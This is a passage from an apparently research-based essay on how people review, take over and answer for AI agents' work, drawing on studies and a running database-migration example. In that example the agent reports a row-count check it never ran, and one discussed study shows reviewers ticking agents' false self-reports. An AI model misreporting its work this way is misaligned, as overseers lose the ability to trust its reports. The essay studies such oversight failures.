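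A more likely explanation is that the agent's path determines which questions a reviewer asks. Omar checks whether the agent kept the newest record of each customer, but never asks whether the newest record is the right one to keep. A participant in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* described the same difficulty with agents that cite their sources: "We can only validate by the path they go through". Reviewers may also treat the agent's choice as a clue, as card players could with the "Maximize" program's choices. That would be reasonable to the extent that the agent usually chooses well.

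### Code that passes its tests

Most studies of people reviewing agents measure whether the reviewers find errors, rather than how they judge the agent's decisions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The researchers varied whether the agent's code was correct and whether automatic checks exposed the fault. Participants could read and edit the code, test it with their own inputs and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

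| Agent's code | Automatic checks | Defects fixed | Confidence in the solution (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Passed | None to fix | Not reported |
| Silent defect | Passed | 28 of 71 (39%) | 4.13 on average |
| Visible failure | Failed, with a comment about the fault | Rate not reported | Not reported |

Dissanayake and colleagues write that participants readily identified the visible failures. A detection rate for these failures would mean little, because participants could not move on until the checks passed.

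Silent defects varied greatly in difficulty. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a gym member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and nine of the 12 people who had this task fixed it. In another, code meant to merge overlapping class times also merged classes where one began exactly as the other ended. Only one of 12 people fixed that, yet average confidence was 4.08, close to the average for all silent defects. Participants gave a confidence rating of 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix. Without ratings for correct code, though, it is impossible to tell whether people felt slightly less sure when something was wrong.

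Participants did look for errors. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did more than run the required checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each attempt broke down, and their counts account for all 43 failures:

- In 6 tasks, participants relied on the required checks alone.
- In 23, they checked only in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.
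- In 5, they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't the actual one.
- In 5, they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise what it meant.
- In 4, they recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

Testing a charge followed by an equal refund, for instance, would reveal the refund error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it.

Poor detection alone does not show a path effect, because people can miss errors for reasons unrelated to who made the earlier choices. Participants who relied on the required checks may have been inattentive, and many of the others may have lacked the necessary knowledge. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A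 reviewer of a long trace may also never reach the step that matters.

The study also had no group that reviewed the same faulty code with a different history, since everyone delegated the code to the agent. Dissanayake and colleagues do discuss a mismatch between authorship and responsibility, in which users must answer for code they neither wrote nor closely followed. Their evidence comes from interviews, not from a comparison with code that people wrote themselves.

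In the study's one result about history, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive because the second figure comes from only six people. Even if it holds, it reflects changing trust or the order of cases rather than a path effect, because the failure occurred in a different task.

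### Does a better trace help?

If reviewers miss errors because traces are long or confusing, changing the display should help. The other two studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested this with twelve people each. In the second, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues varied how the interface summarised a completed run. One format was a flowchart of the agent's steps, another was a short text with links to the evidence, and a third listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants could always open the full trace.

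| Summary format | Correct verdicts on wrong outputs | Correct verdicts on right outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

The ranking of the formats is uncertain because each was tested on a different set of three tasks, and the errors in the tasks for the list of requirements may have been easier to find. Participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they most often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable", and added that they might have followed a similar one. A sensible plan can still contain a misread price or an unjustified assumption, and a flowchart shows the plan more clearly than it shows such errors.

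In the third study, twelve new participants each judged four runs with the ordinary trace and four with a new interface, which added requirements, assumptions and links to the relevant parts of the trace. Half of the outputs in each set were wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new interface (Hedges' g = 0.18, 95% interval −0.52 to 0.94). The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs with either interface. The whole difference in accuracy came from two correct outputs that people rejected with the ordinary trace.

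With the new interface, people found errors in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but the interval for this difference includes zero. They were also more confident when they accepted a wrong output, averaging 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64 with the ordinary interface (g = 0.85, 0.01 to 1.88). The new interface's design may have contributed to this, because the researchers wrote its annotations by hand from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported in the trace that it had met a requirement, participants saw a green tick beside it. In the migration, the false report about the row counts would also get a tick.

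Trace2Flow, an interface for reviewing an agent's work after a task, had more success. It uses a language model to turn a completed trace into a diagram of connected steps. Reviewers can open a step to inspect its inputs and outputs or run it again. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 regular users of AI agents a chat window with the agent's progress and results, and added the diagram in some sessions. The users correctly judged whether the agent had completed the task in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of 23 without it.

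The diagram helped most when the error changed the structure of the work. In one task, the written instructions had mixed up two groups of articles, so the relevant ones went to the wrong place. Five of 6 people noticed with the diagram, compared with 1 of 6 without it. The participants had inherited this mistake from whoever wrote the instructions, and the agent had followed them as written. In another task, the agent treated a fictional place on a CV as if it were in Europe. Three of 6 people noticed with the diagram and 2 of 6 without it, so the diagram added little there.

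People who checked only the output reached the right verdict in 1 of 10 sessions. One of them saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the final spreadsheet, and assumed the screening had worked. Those who compared different sources, such as the instructions and the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. But participants chose how to check, so the more careful or skilled ones may have been more likely to compare sources.

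The improvement is harder to interpret because every run in the study contained an error, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%. The diagram may have helped people see errors, or it may partly have made them more suspicious. The study would have needed to include correct runs to distinguish between these explanations.

### Doing the task or watching a recording

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to varying who made the earlier choices. The study used online tasks, such as buying a product or posting a comment, on websites that each contained a dark pattern. A dark pattern is a design that manipulates users, such as a box that is already ticked to share their data. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web agent, doing eight. While watching, they could pause the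 recording, signal approval by letting it continue, or signal disagreement by skipping it.

When participants watched the agent, they seemed to pay attention mainly to what it selected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Others inspected only the browser tab the agent had opened. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they watched the agent do and 59% of those they did themselves. By a rough calculation, this difference is less than 1.5 standard errors, so the interviews are better evidence of narrowed attention than the percentages.

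Yet participants avoided the manipulation more often when they watched. Tang and colleagues report an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show higher avoidance in ten, the same in four and lower in two. They attribute the improvement to caution, because people often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, even if they hadn't recognised the manipulation.

The agent itself probably accounts for much of this success. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without a human overseer, it avoided the manipulation in eleven tasks and stopped to ask for confirmation in the other five. Participants who watched recordings avoided the manipulation at least 91% of the time in each of the eleven tasks, where they may only have had to let the recording play. In the other five, avoidance ranged from 25% to 82%, with a simple average of 54%, compared with 33% when people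 worked alone. Each task's rate comes from only about eleven people, but the results suggest that a direct question from the agent may help, even when people's attention has narrowed to the agent's path.

This comparison also can't establish a path effect. People who worked alone chose which pages to open and which products to compare, so they saw different evidence from people who watched the agent. They also had to do the work, while the viewers had to follow a moving screen and a written plan at the same time. To isolate the effect of having made the choices, the researchers could have shown one person's recorded clicks to another, stopped both at the same page, and asked each what to do next.

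## Taking over a task part-way and answering for the result

A reviewer who finds a fault can send the work back, but someone who takes over a task has to continue from where it stopped. Suppose Omar approves table seven and the agent then gets stuck partway through table eight. The company needs the new database by the weekend, so Omar stops the agent and finishes the migration himself.

### What the new person is missing

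Omar has the tables and the script. Unless he can find them in the log, he lacks:

- The goal as the agent understood it. Dana asked it to move the customer records, and it may have assumed that closed accounts didn't count.
- The options it rejected. If the agent tried exporting a table by hand and found that long names got cut off, Omar could waste a morning discovering the same problem.
- Obligations that are still open, such as a promise Dana made to the finance team about field names.
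- Actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the old copies of the converted tables.

Stopping the agent can add to the confusion. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and distinguished interruption, where a person pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, where the person also takes over the work. They point out that the usefulness of either control depends on how the system handles actions in progress. It could abort at once, finish the current step, or undo it. If the agent had copied 40,000 of 90,000 customers into table eight when Omar pressed stop, aborting would leave the table incomplete, and running the script again might enter those 40,000 customers twice.

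In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) tested how well six LLMs take over tasks that another agent has left unfinished. In one type of task, the first agent has already updated a customer's delivery address, and the successor has to recognise this and avoid doing it again. In others, the successor has to keep to a plan the user chose earlier while taking account of facts that have changed since, or keep track of failed attempts and files it must not edit.

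Each successor continued 739 such tasks with different amounts of information. GPT-5.4, which did best, met every requirement in 45% of tasks when it saw only the end of the log, 52% when it saw structured notes of the same length, and 58% when it saw the whole history. These figures understate how well it did, because some tasks had 17 requirements. A successor that met each one 97% of the time would meet all 17 in about 60% of tasks (0.97¹⁷ ≈ 0.60). With the whole history, GPT-5.4 met about 95% of the requirements in an average task.

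The benchmark probably exaggerates how much history matters in ordinary work, since the researchers kept only tasks that a successor couldn't do without it. But they also found a reason not to rely on the end of a log, where a hurried person would naturally start. Li and colleagues searched the logs of a separate set of 300 coding tasks for mentions of the files that mattered. In 217 of them, they found at least one such file mentioned in the earlier part of the log and none in the most recent part.

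### Out of the loop

Better notes may not be enough, because people also learn about a task by doing it. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris published an experiment on the "out-of-the-loop performance problem", in which people who have been supervising an automated system are poorly prepared to take over when it fails. Participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system (a program that gives advice in a specialist field), which the researchers then made fail. Participants with a weaker grasp of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought their grasp was weaker most likely because they had shifted from actively working through the task to passively receiving information about it.

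Endsley calls this grasp situation awareness and divides it into noticing what is there, understanding what it means for the task, and anticipating what will happen next. Omar can notice that table eight is half full, but to know whether that is a problem, he has to understand how the script handles a restart.

Even if researchers studying path effects show Dana and Omar the same log, she may understand it better because she worked through Monday's decisions and he only read about them. Any difference at work between people who made the earlier decisions and people who inherited them could therefore come partly from understanding rather than attachment.

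Letting people watch an agent work may help them keep track of what it is doing. For *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an agent that worked step by step on a shared canvas in Figma, a design program. Ten professional designers used it for two tasks of 15 and 25 minutes. All ten could anticipate its next steps. Five noticed that it had misunderstood the task, and four realised from watching it that their own instructions had been unclear. The study had no group that worked without the visible steps, so the comparison with ordinary agents relies on the designers' memories of other tools.

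The designers saw chances to step in but often held back because the agent sometimes misread or reversed their edits. Son and colleagues then built a second version that tracked what the user was doing and adjusted its plan. Twelve designers used it over two days, and they worked at the same time as the agent in about a third of 255 exchanges. Some completed parts the agent hadn't reached yet, while others copied an unfinished design and developed it separately. They were therefore taking over small parts of a task they had been following, which is much easier than taking over a whole task.

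Most of the first ten designers also said that watching had made them more aware of how they would like things done. If people form opinions about an agent's choices while watching it and later take over, those opinions may affect how they judge the next step, as with the supervisors who had agreed or disagreed with a hire. Keeping overseers in the loop could therefore improve their understanding while making them less impartial, though no study here has tested for the second effect.

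### Combining a person's notes with the system's records

When one person hands a task to another, the outgoing worker's notes may contradict the system's records. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) tested software that combines the two. Thirteen students played a game in which they moved around a building, fetched medicines and carried messages for five patients. The game stopped after ten minutes, with a memory puzzle in the middle as a distraction. No player could finish, so every patient still needed something. The students then had five minutes to write a report for someone who had never seen the game.

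The game also kept a log of which rooms the player entered and what they picked up or delivered. By design, the log left out conversations, in which patients said what they needed. The software extracted facts from the log and the student's report, matched them up, flagged contradictions and dropped facts that later events had made obsolete. An LLM then wrote a new report from the result. For comparison, the researchers also produced one report from the log alone and another by giving the same LLM the unprocessed log and student's report.

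They scored each report by how much searching it would save a successor. If a patient could be in any of five rooms and the report narrowed this to two, it earned 1 − 2/5 = 60% of the cost of searching all five. False facts carried a separate cost, and the researchers combined the two into one figure:

total cost = searching the report fails to save + 3 × cost of false facts

The researchers used a multiplier of 3 because they assumed that a successor who goes to the wrong room has to start searching again anyway. The table gives medians in their units of search effort.

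| Report | Cost of false facts | Total cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own | 136 | 1,151 |
| From the log alone | 0 | 275 |
| From both, after reconciling them | 46 | 370 |
| From both, written directly by the LLM | 180 | 773 |
| From both, after reconciling them, newer LLM | 0 | 233 |
| From both, written directly by the newer LLM | 0 | 203 |

Reconciling the sources saved far more searching than the student's report did (549 units against 159), and more than the log alone. But among the older LLM's reports, the log alone scored best overall because the formula penalises false facts heavily. A smaller multiplier for false facts would favour the reconciled report. Bishop and colleagues chose the multiplier by hand, so they based their conclusions on the formula's two parts separately. With the newer LLM, GPT-5.6-terra, the reconciling software no longer had a clear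 advantage over giving the model both sources.

Nobody took over any of these games, so the figures for what a successor would save are estimates. The scores also count only facts about the current state, but on average 35% of the clauses in the students' reports were advice, such as working on one patient at a time. This advice can include dead ends the writer has already ruled out, which is some of the information Omar needs most.

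### How errors survive a handover

Most of the false facts in the older LLM's reconciled reports came from the students, who had misremembered names, places and details of tasks. The software could correct a mistake if the log contradicted it, but mistakes about what a patient had said went into the new report because there was nothing to check them against.

In the migration, the agent's summary corresponds to the student's report. Comparing it with the log would show that the agent never ran the row-count comparison it reported on Monday. But in the system that Bishop and colleagues tested, the final text did not mark which statements had support from only one source. Omar could read that the row counts matched without knowing that the only evidence was the agent's own claim. Labelling such statements would be a simple improvement, and the software already stores the necessary information.

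Doctors worry about a similar problem called diagnostic momentum. One doctor writes down a tentative diagnosis, the next copies it without the doubts, and to the third it looks established. A fair test would give doctors identical findings and vary only whether the notes include a predecessor's mistaken diagnosis. The patient game covers only the first part, in which an error gets into the notes and survives editing. It can't show whether a reader would have believed the error or noticed that something was wrong.

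### Handoff debt

To find out which information helps a successor most, several successors have to take over the same unfinished work. KC and Budathoki (2026) did this with coding agents in *Handoff Debt*. They use "handoff debt" for the extra effort a successor spends because the predecessor's work is opaque or incomplete. The successors were all LLMs, so the results show which information helps a model, not how a person would use it.

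The experiment began with 75 software faults from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems with tests that show whether a repair works. An agent running the Qwen model started on each one. The researchers froze its work at up to three points: after its first edit to the source code, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. This produced 181 handover points. At each of them, a successor took over with one of four kinds of information:

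- the files alone
- the files and the predecessor's full log
- the files and a summary in ordinary prose
- the files and structured notes, with fixed entries for matters such as changed files, test results and remaining uncertainty

Three models served as successors, for a total of 2,172 runs (181 × 4 × 3). The table shows the median number of events (actions and their results) in each successor's run, and the share of handover points at which the final code passed the official tests.

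| Information | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files alone | 99 events, 46% solved | 49 events, 43% solved | 175 events, 34% solved |
| Files and full log | 41 events, 52% solved | 21 events, 49% solved | 73 events, 49% solved |
| Files and summary | 53 events, 51% solved | 33 events, 44% solved | 123 events, 44% solved |
| Files and structured notes | 55 events, 51% solved | 39 events, 44% solved | 125 events, 45% solved |

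Every kind of information about the predecessor's work reduced the effort of every successor, but the effect on success was smaller. Notes and summaries reliably raised the share of tasks solved only for Devstral, which had the most trouble when it had only the files. A successor without notes could often work out what had happened, but only by repeating much of the work.

The files alone were least sufficient after a failed test, when a successor can't tell from them what failed or what the latest edit was meant to fix. In these cases, information about the past raised the solved rate by up to 13 percentage points for Qwen and 19 for Devstral. Only 31 handover points followed a failed test, so these gains amount to four and six extra solutions.

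In 61 of the 181 cases, the code was already correct when the successor took over, and the successor only had to leave it alone. By a rough calculation from the published percentages, Devstral left at least 14 of these 61 failing the tests when it worked from the files alone. Some managers write off a predecessor's sound work to protect their own reputation, but missing information alone may cause the same mistake. Omar, too, might "repair" an odd-looking rule in the script that the agent had added for a good reason.

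The full log saved the models the most effort, but it would be a poor choice for a person. It gave the successor a median starting prompt of 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 for the summary or the structured notes. In ordinary English, 87,000 characters would be about 15,000 words, or an hour's reading. Omar would probably do better with the notes, if he can look up the relevant part of the log when something in them seems doubtful. KC and Budathoki similarly told their successor models to treat whatever they received as historical evidence and to check the files before relying on it.

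### Having chosen and being blamed

Once Omar has finished the migration, he may have to answer for all ten tables, including the six that the agent converted before he was involved. In the escalation experiments, personal responsibility meant only that a participant had made the earlier choice. Attributed responsibility is the blame, credit or duty to answer that people assign afterwards, and they may assign it to someone who didn't make that choice. Dana chose the custom script, but she may escape blame if the damage turns out to come from how the agent handled duplicate customers. Omar made neither choice, but he may be blamed because his name is on the last approval.

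Blame can also influence a decision without producing a path effect, because expected blame is a future consequence rather than a fact about who made the earlier choice, like the damage to Dana's reputation considered earlier. An experimenter who compares authors with inheritors therefore has to ensure that both expect the same blame for the same result. Otherwise, a difference in incentives will look like loyalty to one's own choice.

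### How much choice an overseer needs to feel responsible

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied how responsible overseers feel when a system limits their options. In a preregistered online experiment, 274 people watched ten short videos of a delivery drone flying itself. Each time the drone ran into trouble, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one as unsafe. The right action was always available in the first nine videos, but in the last video every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

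People with only one available action felt less responsible than people in the other groups, and felt that they had caused the crash less and understood it less. Having two, four or six actions made no reliable difference to how responsible people felt. The abstract says that ratings of the AI system's responsibility did not change, but the results section reports a difference between the groups with one and six actions. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ.

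In the last video, people with six actions had no more power to save the drone than people with one. If their ratings referred to that crash, seeming to have a choice made them feel responsible even though they had no control. But the ratings may also have referred to earlier crashes. In the first nine videos, the only action available to people with one action was the right one, so they made better decisions. People in the other groups had crashed more drones through their own mistakes, and may have had those crashes in mind when they answered.

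Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options as long as the overseer keeps a meaningful choice, and they warn that overseers without one can become scapegoats. A button for rejecting every action is not enough. Participants had one but used it in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone. An approval request has the same weakness if refusing it would leave the database half converted with no other way to finish the conversion.

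The experiment can't show whether feeling responsible changes later decisions, because participants gave their ratings after the last video. They also rated themselves, and nobody else blamed them. To test the effect of blame, the researchers could have told some participants after a crash that they would have to answer for it, and then given everyone another drone to oversee.

### Blame between the person who sets the goal and the AI

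*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports experiments in which British and American participants assigned blame to others. Participants read about an AI system that had hacked hundreds of bank accounts after an exchange with a user named Henry Brown. The researchers varied what Brown had asked for, and in other versions they reversed the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Participants rated the human's blame and the AI's on separate scales from 0 to 100, so the two ratings didn't have to add up to 100.

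| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks the AI for money, and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI decides for itself to get money by hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells the human to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks the human for money, and the human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

When the instruction was harmless, participants put most of the blame on whoever decided to break the law. But they blamed a human who set a harmless goal for an AI about twice as much as an AI that set the same goal for a human (50 versus 26). When one party ordered the crime and the other carried it out, the human got more blame in either role.

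Carro and Lagnado suggest that people assign an AI more blame when it has more autonomy, but their evidence is mixed. In the version where Brown orders the hacking, he is described as "a malicious user", so he differs from Brown in the other versions in his intentions as well as in how much he leaves to the AI. The next two versions vary the AI's autonomy without making Brown a criminal, and there the blame hardly changed.

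Ratings also depended on how many parties the story included. Adding the AI's developer, who had neglected safety tests or ignored their results, lowered the user's ratings but barely changed the AI's. When the story divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, blame for the user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28, although he had done the same thing. The two figures come from separate studies, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the participants. If the effect is real, an incident report that describes the model and the harness separately might lead readers to blame Dana less than one that refers only to "the agent" would.

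None of these stories includes an overseer who approved a step or took over the work, so we can't infer from them how much blame Omar would get. The experiments also ended with the ratings, so participants never decided what Brown or the AI should do next. The results therefore don't show whether assigning or receiving blame changes later decisions.

### Learning the wrong lesson from a late result

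People can change their behaviour after a failure only if they have some idea of what caused it. Working out the cause is harder when the result arrives long after the choices. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this problem with a naval battle game. Once a minute for up to seven minutes, players divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another recommended how many to use for attack. Players saw their final score when the game ended, with any negative score shown as zero.

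The analysis covers 26 players, who each played six games. Scores depended mainly on the timing of the defence, and players did best when they sent defenders out late and a few at a time. But after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late and kept the same defence. They did this less often after a good game. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players misidentified the cause of their losses and so corrected the wrong part of their plan.

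The conclusion is plausible, but the study didn't measure what players blamed. Players answered questions about each adviser after every game, but the analysis doesn't use their answers. A player who attacked later may have wanted to keep aircraft in reserve for defence, which is a reasonable response to losing a carrier even if it didn't work very well. The difficulty of the game also changed between rounds, so some players may have been adapting to a different opponent. The best strategy was the one that had scored highest in these games, and there is no proof that it was optimal.

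These players had made all the earlier choices themselves and could at least try to remember them, but Omar would have to find the cause among choices he never saw. Suppose the finance team finds wrong balances a month after the migration. Omar remembers approving the payment table, so he may decide to check payment tables more carefully in future. If the cause was actually the agent's rule for duplicate customers, that rule will still be in the script when the company uses it again.

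## Do the findings about people apply to overseeing AI agents?

The experiments on investments, card hands and hiring were not about AI agents. To predict from them how Dana and Omar would differ, one needs an argument with four premises:

1. Having made an earlier choice biases how a person judges the next one.
2. People who oversee an AI agent count as having made its choices.
3. People treat choices they take over from an AI as they would treat choices they take over from a person.
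4. The evidence in front of an overseer is similar to the evidence in the experiments.

If all four hold, Dana should favour continuing with the script more than Omar does, even when both know the same things.

The claim about bias is only moderately well supported. People who had made the earlier choice committed more in the preregistered investment exercise and in the card game, but not in the bus bet or in an investment task with real money. At most, then, a modest tendency in some settings might carry over to overseeing AI agents.

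The other premises also depend on each other. If delegating a task doesn't make Dana the author of what the agent did, then she and Omar are both taking over from a machine, and the research on authors would give no reason to expect them to differ.

### Who made the agent's choices?

In the main experiments, the students who picked a division and the card players who backed a hand knew the alternatives and were free to choose them, and their second decision was about the same thing as their first. An overseer can be involved in an agent's choices in at least four ways, and some of these are far from meeting those conditions.

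| Involvement | In the migration | Does the person compare known options? | Closest evidence about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the instruction | Dana asks for a custom script | Yes, for whatever the instruction settles | People who set a goal were more committed to it than people who inherited it |
| Approving a plan | Dana accepts the agent's list of steps | Sometimes | Supervisors who had agreed with a hire gave higher ratings |
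| Approving a single step | Omar allows the conversion of table seven | Usually only yes or no | Drone overseers with one available action felt less responsible |
| Not objecting | Dana lets the agent pick a date format | No | None |

Writing the instruction is the clearest case. Dana preferred a custom script to the vendor's tool, which is much like preferring one division to another. But she is the author only of what the instruction settles. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some idea of how much that is. The company had a model read about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, list the meaningful decisions in each one, and attribute each decision to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A typical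 user would then inherit most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan, even after making most of the plan themselves.

Anthropic sells the agent. The percentages also depend on which choices the model recognised as decisions. If the model missed choices that the agent made without mentioning them, such as a rule for handling duplicate customers, people made a smaller share of the decisions than the percentages suggest.

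Approving a plan can involve a lot of choosing or almost none. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. The developers described setting limits and standing instructions beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it while it runs, and reviewing the result. Some put a lot of effort into joint planning. They told the agent which of several approaches to take, questioned its design, and sometimes wrote the central piece of code themselves. These developers made choices much as the participants in the experiments did. Someone who reads a list of steps, sees nothing wrong and clicks "accept" hasn't compared the plan with any alternative, though they may have come to agree with it.

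The developers also tended to assume that the agent had followed the agreed plan. One looked at the plan and didn't care what happened in between. This could lead an author to become attached to choices she didn't make. If Dana likes the plan and assumes the agent followed it, she may also approve of steps she never saw, although nobody seems to have tested this.

But some developers did not talk about the resulting code as their own. "It's not your code you're reviewing, it's somebody else's," said one. Another imagined agents regenerating all the code whenever the requirements changed, and said, "There's no attachment that we have to the code." A third did the opposite of escalating. They found that correcting a stray agent didn't work, so they would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

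These remarks count against treating overseers as authors, but not very strongly. The remark about "somebody else's" code concerned how slowly people read unfamiliar code, not whether they would abandon it. Participants mostly delegated small tasks, so they lost little by starting again. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and one company's habits may not be typical.

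People have even less to choose from when they approve single steps. A typical permission request offers one action and a way to refuse it, which puts users in a position close to that of the drone overseers who had a single action available. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of the permission requests they see, and frequent requests lead to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention. Most of the requested actions may be harmless, so the 93% doesn't prove carelessness.

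However, people who were only told that they had made the first decision escalated about as much as people who really had. A log entry reading "approved by Omar" might therefore make Omar feel that he had made the decision, even if he barely read the request.

The evidence is weakest for people who merely didn't object to the agent's earlier choice. None of the escalation experiments described so far treated silence as the earlier choice, yet people often stay silent while agents work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some of them were evidently watching. When they didn't interrupt, their silence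 could have meant agreement, inattention or absence. The developers in the interviews rarely monitored agents live.

Passi and Singh (2026) offer a way to tell these cases apart in *The Oversight Fallacy*. They conclude from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that people can oversee a system effectively only if they know what it can do, see enough of its actions, have real control over it, and intervene in time. A person's silence about a step can hardly count as a choice if they couldn't have known about it or stopped it.

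Choosing between approaches fits the experiments better than approving an agent's work does. A person who picks one of several approaches has seen the alternatives and rejected them, as the students in the investment exercise had. In a large sample of cases where Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user such a choice (35%), while only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. If the agent had asked Dana whether to keep the newest or the oldest record of each duplicate customer, she would have chosen that rule herself, rather than just approving a table that followed it.

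Older evidence suggests that delegating work to software can weaken the influence of past effort on people's decisions. *Beating Irrationality* analysed data from about 7,000 online auctions in which people pay for every bid they place. People who had put more effort into bidding were more likely to honour sunk costs, but this tendency was significantly weaker in decisions they made after leaving the bidding to a program. The proposed explanation is that delegating took less effort. But bidders chose when to delegate, and may have done so in auctions they cared less about. The result also concerns effort already spent, so it is only weak evidence about the influence of having chosen something.

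On this evidence, the decision to write a custom script is Dana's, and so is any other choice she made from options she could see. The experiments don't support treating the date format as her decision. They give only weak support for expecting that approving table seven will bias Omar when he gets to table eight.

### Taking over from a machine

No published experiment appears to compare human and AI predecessors in a decision about whether to continue. The card game comes closest, but its players took over only from a program, so it can't show whether a human predecessor would have had more influence.

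Research on advice is a partial substitute, because an agent that asks permission to continue is in effect recommending it. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt found that people put more into a failing project when experts advised them to continue, and less when experts advised them to withdraw. An agent's recommendation might influence Dana and Omar similarly, which could hide any difference between them. But those experiments studied expert advice in general, not advice from AI systems.

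*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) compared AI advice with human advice in a preregistered experiment with 572 people. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they chose to give. Each participant made a single decision, with no earlier choice to continue or abandon.

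*People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026) reports that people hold back when their competitor is labelled an optimising machine, so the label alone seems to affect how they compete. They may hold back because they expect to lose, and competing against an agent is different from inheriting its choices. The result still makes it risky to assume that people respond to machines and humans in the same way.

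People also divide responsibility differently when one party is an AI. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments with 200 people each, using descriptions adapted from real bail cases. One experiment varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human, and the other varied whether the decision-maker was. Participants blamed AIs and humans to a similar degree, but gave humans more responsibility for duties still ahead, such as protecting the defendant's rights. If this holds for agents, Omar might blame the agent for a bad rule as readily as he would blame Dana, but not expect it to look after the remaining tables. He might then see the migration as his own job sooner than if he had taken over from a colleague.

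The interviews with developers suggest that people can be either harsher or more lenient with a machine than with a person. One developer said that when an agent added to a large existing system, they sometimes checked its code "more stringently than if it was a person". Another, working with an unfamiliar software library, usually had to trust the model because they had no way to judge it.

Overseers may also carry over trust from their experience of AI on other tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 240 people worked with an AI on three tasks and estimated its accuracy. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. Once people's beliefs were accounted for, the AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task had no detectable influence. Suppose Omar finished last month's reports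 believing the agent was right 90% of the time, while Dana put it at 70%. He would start the migration with an estimate about 6 points higher than hers. That difference could hide a real effect of authorship or be mistaken for one.

### A page of results or a log of hundreds of steps

A student in the investment exercise saw a short set of financial results for both divisions. Anthropic reports that each prompt to Claude Code leads to about 10 actions and 2,400 words of output on average, and that a typical session has about four prompts. That makes roughly 40 actions and 10,000 words per session, which would take about 40 minutes to read if it were all ordinary prose. A single prompt sometimes leads to more than 100 actions.

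Voudouris and colleagues list bottlenecks in human supervision, including limited attention, limited expertise and limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise. The last of these is the clearest difference between the two situations, because the students could compare the chosen division with the rejected one, while Omar has no log of a migration with the vendor's tool.

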